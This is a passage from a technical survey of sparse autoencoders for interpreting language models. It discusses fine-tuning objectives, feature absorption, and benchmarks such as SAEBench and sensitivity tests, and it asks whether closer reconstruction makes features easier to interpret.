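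Nobody seems to have run the fresh-SAE test on a model adapted with LoRA. The test would compare a new SAE trained on the adapted model with a new one trained on the original. If the adapted model's SAE had a smaller loss gap, adaptation would have made the model easier to encode. Otherwise, the adapters would only have learned to compensate for the errors of the SAE used during adaptation.

### Have public SAE suites adopted an end-to-end stage?

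Only partly. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained every SAE on squared error and then fine-tuned "a select few" end to end. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta},$$

with $\alpha$ defined as before. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives Karvonen's loss, and $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary squared error. The paper's overview of the released SAEs doesn't mark which ones had this stage, and its evaluation section doesn't compare them with the rest. The suite therefore shows that the method is practical on Gemma 3 models but adds no evidence about how well it works.

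*Qwen-Scope*, from 2026, describes no such stage. Its SAEs train on squared error with a small extra loss that keeps latents from dying. The suite has 544 SAEs, covering 272 layers across seven models at two sparsity levels. Fine-tuning each on 25 million tokens would require running the language models with gradients on 13.6 billion tokens in total, whereas SAEs trained on squared error can share activations. Pretraining takes far more compute than that, so compute was probably not the only reason to leave the stage out. The mixed benchmark results for TopK SAEs, the kind *Qwen-Scope* uses, give little reason to add it unless one plans to run the model on the reconstructions.

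Neither suite comes with adapters for its language models.

### The approaches side by side

| Approach | What changes | Cost | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE, KL only | The whole SAE, trained from scratch | 2 to 3.5 times the training time of a standard SAE in GPT-2 small | The language model, but not its usual path through the later layers |
| End-to-end SAE with downstream term | The whole SAE, trained from scratch | About the same as KL only | The language model, and its later activations about as well as with a standard SAE |
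| KL+MSE fine-tuning | An existing SAE's encoder and decoder | 15 to 25 million tokens | The language model, and probably most latents' triggers |
| Adapters after the SAE | The later layers of the model | 15 to 25 million tokens | The SAE, L0 and every latent's triggers |
| Adapters in every layer (TopK only) | The whole model, at low rank | 15 to 100 million tokens | The SAE's weights and $k$, but not which latents fire |
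| Joint training | The model and the SAEs | A full training run of the model, with SAEs attached | Nothing from an existing model or SAE |

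## Does closer reconstruction make features easier to interpret?

Closer reconstruction does not reliably make features easier to interpret. A wider SAE reconstructs activations more closely, and automated judges find its latents easier to describe, but those latents also fail more often to fire on text that fits their descriptions. Among SAEs of different types, the ones that reconstruct best often do worse on other tests. The usual interpretability scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, since SAEs trained on random networks can score nearly as well.

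### Sparsity, fidelity and interpretability

Researchers train SAEs for sparsity (few active latents) and fidelity (a close reconstruction) because they can measure both without knowing what the model's features are. They hope the resulting latents will also be interpretable, meaning that someone can say what a latent responds to and what it does, and correctly predict this on new text.

Closer reconstruction does not necessarily make features easier to interpret, as two extreme cases show. Principal components, which Karvonen and colleagues use as a baseline in SAEBench, reconstruct every activation perfectly, but nearly all of them are active at every token, and they are much harder to describe than SAE latents. At the other extreme, an SAE with unlimited latents could give each activation its own latent. It would have an L0 of 1 and no reconstruction error, but it would be a lookup table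 whose latents capture nothing that different activations have in common.

Raising L0 improves fidelity because each extra latent gives the reconstruction another direction to use, and a well-trained encoder can leave that latent near zero if it doesn't help. But a reader then has to interpret more latents at each token, and the latents may match the model's features less closely. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 percent of the features at $k = 20$ and 23.4 percent at $k = 50$.

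Extra width helps reconstruction because the SAE has more directions to choose from. The earlier activation $(3, 1)$ contains two features, along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and with $k = 1$ the toy SAE could reconstruct only the first. If we add a latent with direction $(0.95, 0.32)$, it fires at about 3.16 and reconstructs the whole activation almost exactly. But the new latent represents a particular mixture of the two features, which is usually harder to use than a separate latent for each.

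In SAEBench, a lower L0 often made latents easier for people to interpret, while a higher L0 improved reconstruction and scores on RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents changes one fact without disturbing others. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Wider SAEs recovered more of the loss and scored higher on automated interpretability, but in most types of SAE, greater width made absorption worse.

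### Why does sparsity cause absorption?

Absorption happens when a latent for a general property fails to activate on an input with that property because a more specific latent already represents it. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along $(1, 0)$ and everything else about snakes along $(0, 1)$. Then "snake" has the activation $(1, 1)$, and "stone" has $(1, 0)$ if we ignore the rest of its meaning.

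The obvious SAE has one latent for each direction, so both fire on "snake". But an SAE can also reconstruct the two words like this:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction | Activation on "stone" | Activation on "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| "Snake" | $(0, 1.41)$ | $(0.71, 0.71)$ | 0 | 1.41 |

The snake latent now reconstructs both parts of the activation, and the S latent's encoder has learned not to activate on "snake". Both SAEs reconstruct both words exactly, but the second uses one latent for "snake" instead of two.

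Training therefore favours the second SAE. On "snake", an L0 penalty falls from 2 to 1 and an L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another latent, which can lower the squared error. The SAE with absorption looks better on a plot of fidelity against sparsity.

However, its S latent is less reliable. It activates only on text containing a word that starts with S, so a person would label it "starts with S" and find no counterexample among its activations. But it doesn't activate on "snake", so a researcher studying how the model spells that word might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter.

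Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on 95 percent of tokens starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5 percent. The same can happen whenever one property implies another, as being a pig implies being a mammal. In real SAEs, the general latent often fires weakly rather than not at all, and several specific latents together represent the rest of the general property.

Adapters placed after the SAE can't repair this, since they leave the S latent silent on "snake".

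### Did better reconstruction predict better results on SAEBench?

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences between types should come from their design.

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best fidelity for its sparsity, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. (Gated and P-anneal SAEs are also attempts to improve on the ReLU design.) Although Matryoshka ranked only fifth on fidelity, it had the best scores on five of the eight measures at an L0 of 40 to 200: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues put its lead on absorption and SCR at 30 to 40 percent.

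A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries. Its first few latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on up to the full set:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of group sizes.

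This penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest group contains the S latent but not the snake latent. On "snake", whose activation is $(1, 1)$, that group has a squared error of 2 if the S latent is silent and 1 if it fires. Training therefore pushes general latents in the early groups to keep firing when a specific latent also applies. The SAE loses some fidelity because it can't optimize all its latents solely for the full reconstruction.

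Increasing width had a similar effect. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved fidelity for every type of SAE, but most types scored worse on SCR, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Absorption worsened for all types, though only slightly for Matryoshka. In the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, larger widths improved fidelity and automated interpretability but worsened absorption, SCR and TPP.

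ReLU SAEs had the worst fidelity and also scored worst on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. So a large gap in fidelity may indicate a generally poor SAE, but the smaller gaps among the better types are weak predictors of their other scores.

Matryoshka's lead is also less certain because Chanin found two of the five results, SCR and TPP, unreliable. Of the other three, sparse probing gave a narrow range of scores in SAEBench, so RAVEL and absorption are the best evidence for Matryoshka. Chanin did not audit absorption because it diagnoses one specific fault, not overall quality. Karvonen and colleagues also report that Matryoshka's SCR advantage disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and similar concepts poorly.

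Chanin's audit also helps explain why researchers keep optimising fidelity. He trained four closely related Matryoshka SAEs, each from three random seeds, and found that only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the remaining 27, including probing with one latent, a different SAE scored best for each seed. A researcher who makes a small change to an SAE can therefore easily check whether squared error fell, but usually can't tell whether the latents became easier to interpret.

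### Do interpretability scores depend on what the model learned?

Automated interpretability scores should be low for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ on the trained models and on random versions of them. In one, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training.

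A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge which tokens activate them. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for random and trained models overlapped, while the smallest models showed a larger gap. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared. Fidelity scores were also broadly similar for trained and random models.

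The SAEs of random models seem to do well because their latents are simple. A random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can find a latent that fires on that word. The description "fires on the word *table*" is accurate and easy to test. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The interpretability score does not take this difference into account.

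Other tests distinguish the trained model more clearly. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B, the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability but much better on sparse probing and SCR. Given Chanin's other results, this supports sparse probing as a test more than it supports SCR.

### Can SAEs with random parts match trained ones?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B in four versions: an ordinary one, one with its decoder frozen at random directions, one with its encoder frozen at random weights, and one whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

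| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.72 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen at random | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The explained variance is for JumpReLU SAEs at an L0 of 160, and the other scores are for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160 or more. The automated interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the one kept near random.

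Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but this is mainly true of the version whose directions are kept near their random starting points. Those directions can still move substantially, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting point allows a turn of 37 degrees. With 74,000 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2304 dimensions, the best match for any given feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature would raise the similarity to almost 0.7, so this SAE could learn a good deal about the model's features. The fully frozen versions could not, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and RAVEL.

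Probing uses only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, so the frozen decoder's good probing result is less surprising.

Random guessing is also too low a baseline for probing. Korznikov and colleagues compare their scores with 0.50, but Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 at the same layer of the same model by probing single entries of the residual stream, without an SAE. The SAE with the frozen encoder therefore did no better than probing those entries, and a trained SAE scored only about 0.07 higher than they did.

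Their RAVEL result is harder to dismiss because the SAE kept near random scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the fully trained one. RAVEL learns which latents to edit, so it may find a combination that gives the right answer even if the latents don't match the model's features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a related case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model had not used before.

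Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on artificial data is stronger evidence against judging SAEs by fidelity. They generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. Matryoshka's poor result suggests that the best type on SAEBench may not be the best at finding features.

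### Do latents fire on new text that fits their labels?

Automated interpretability mostly tests a latent's description against texts on which the latent fires. The judge also sees texts on which the latent doesn't fire, but these are random passages that rarely fit the description. A latent for "starts with S" could therefore score well even if it doesn't fire on many words that start with S.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such misses directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and asked it to write 10 new ones like them, without describing the latent. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

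Tian and colleagues applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24, though they attribute some of the disagreement to noise in the interpretability score.

Human raters checked the quality of 62 new texts that had failed to activate their latents. They judged 79 percent of these indistinguishable from the latents' real examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that had activated their latents. Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the latents rather than the quality of the texts.

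Six percent of well-described latents is not a large share, but the true figure could be higher. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 latents and kept 2,061, leaving out those that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text was shortened. They acknowledge that this selection may favour simple latents, which probably have higher sensitivity. With only 10 new texts per latent, the test would also usually fail to detect a latent that misses 5 percent of S words.

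Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, both in Gemma Scope and across seven types of SAE. Absorption could be part of the reason, since a wider SAE has a larger number of specific latents that can activate in place of general ones. If a latent is used as a detector, say for harmful requests, the better reconstruction of a wider SAE may not make up for the lower sensitivity.

### Why fidelity still matters

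Interpretable latents are of limited use if the SAE reconstructs the model's activations poorly. If the SAE omits a feature that the model uses to choose its answer, a researcher can label every latent correctly and still explain the answer incorrectly. Interpretability tests can't detect the omission because they examine only the latents in the SAE.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate for how well an SAE preserves a model's predictions. They first record which latents fire on a calibration sample of text, then build a version of the model that runs on the SAE's reconstruction and can use only those latents. With high probability, the original model's expected loss on new text satisfies

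$$R(M) \le \hat{R}(h) + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\,\hat{\eta} + \text{a margin for sampling error}.$$

Here $\hat{R}(h)$ is the measured loss of the restricted version. The term $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted SAE. The last measured quantity, $\hat{\eta}$, is how often a new text needs a latent outside the calibration set, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. (A small uniform probability added to every prediction keeps $\Delta$ finite.)

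Unlike the loss gap, $\hat{\epsilon}$ takes the absolute difference for each text, so an improvement on one can't offset damage on another. The certificate counts as informative if the right-hand side is below the loss of uniform guessing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama, SAEs in later layers were much easier to certify, partly because their errors were amplified less.

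This test is easy to pass, since guessing uniformly over Llama's vocabulary gives a loss of about 11.8 nats. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats and inserting the SAE raises it to 6.8. Then $\hat{R}(h)$ is 6.8 and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is at least 4.8. If we ignore the other two terms, the total could be as low as 11.6, so this badly damaged model could still pass. The size of each term is therefore more useful than whether the model passes.

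The same inequality should work for an adapted model, since it only requires a fixed substitute to compare with the original. Fine-tuning that narrowed the differences in loss would improve the certificate, but a better certificate would not show that the latents had become easier to understand. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say explicitly that their certificate doesn't cover interpretability.

### Could more faithful latents be harder to interpret?

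Karvonen, who proposed the short KL+MSE fine-tune, conjectures that closer reconstruction could make features harder to interpret, because the model's representations may be entangled. Suppose a model uses a single direction for text that is both formal and French, and later layers never separate the two. One latent for "formal French" would be faithful to the model. Two latents, "formal" and "French", would be easier to label, but they would describe a distinction that the model doesn't make. In a real model, the faithful latent might have no short description.

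The benchmark results after KL+MSE fine-tuning are too mixed to settle whether the conjecture is right. A better test would fine-tune several copies of one SAE with different weights on the KL term, keeping the width, L0 and training data the same. Another copy, trained on squared error alone, would separate the effect of the objective from that of extra training. If the conjecture is right, the copies with lower KL divergence should do worse on sensitivity and on probing across many datasets.

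Even then, the output objective might have harmed the latents for some other reason. An experiment with small artificial models would help rule this out. One could build two models that do the same task, one with separate directions for its features and one with entangled directions. The conjecture predicts a conflict between fidelity and interpretability only in the entangled model.

### Training some latents to be interpretable

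Some of an SAE's latents can be trained to match chosen concepts, rather than left to emerge on their own. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP, a model that encodes images. It starts with a Matryoshka SAE of 65,536 latents and gives each latent two scores. The interpretability score measures how well the images that activate the latent match a word from a fixed list. The steerability score compares that word with a vision-language model's description of a blank white image, generated while the latent is switched on.

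Of the latents, 39 percent were above average on interpretability, 44 percent on steerability, and 19 percent on both. Kulkarni and colleagues present the last figure as a serious weakness, but it would be about 17 percent if the two scores were unrelated. The more interesting result is that a latent's label is a poor predictor of whether switching it on will produce the labelled concept. The SAE also lacked many concepts a user might want, covering 96 percent of one standard list of visual concepts but only 28 percent of 20,000 common English words.

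Kulkarni and colleagues deleted the latents with the lowest combined scores, froze the others and added new units, each tied to a concept the user chooses. Across several image-to-text and image-generation models, this raised interpretability by an average of 32.1 percent and steerability by 14.5 percent.

Some of that gain comes from the deletions. If half the latents scored 0.2 and half scored 0.4, deleting the lower half would raise the average from 0.3 to 0.4, a 33 percent gain, without improving any latent.

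Deleting latents also reduces fidelity, because even a latent that nobody can describe may carry information that the reconstruction needs. To recover some of that fidelity, Kulkarni and colleagues train the new units to reduce squared error as well as to match their concepts and steer the output. Their headline results don't include reconstruction, so the overall loss of fidelity is unclear. Training on squared error could also make the new units harder to interpret, since a unit labelled "dog" can lower the error by carrying leftover information unrelated to dogs.
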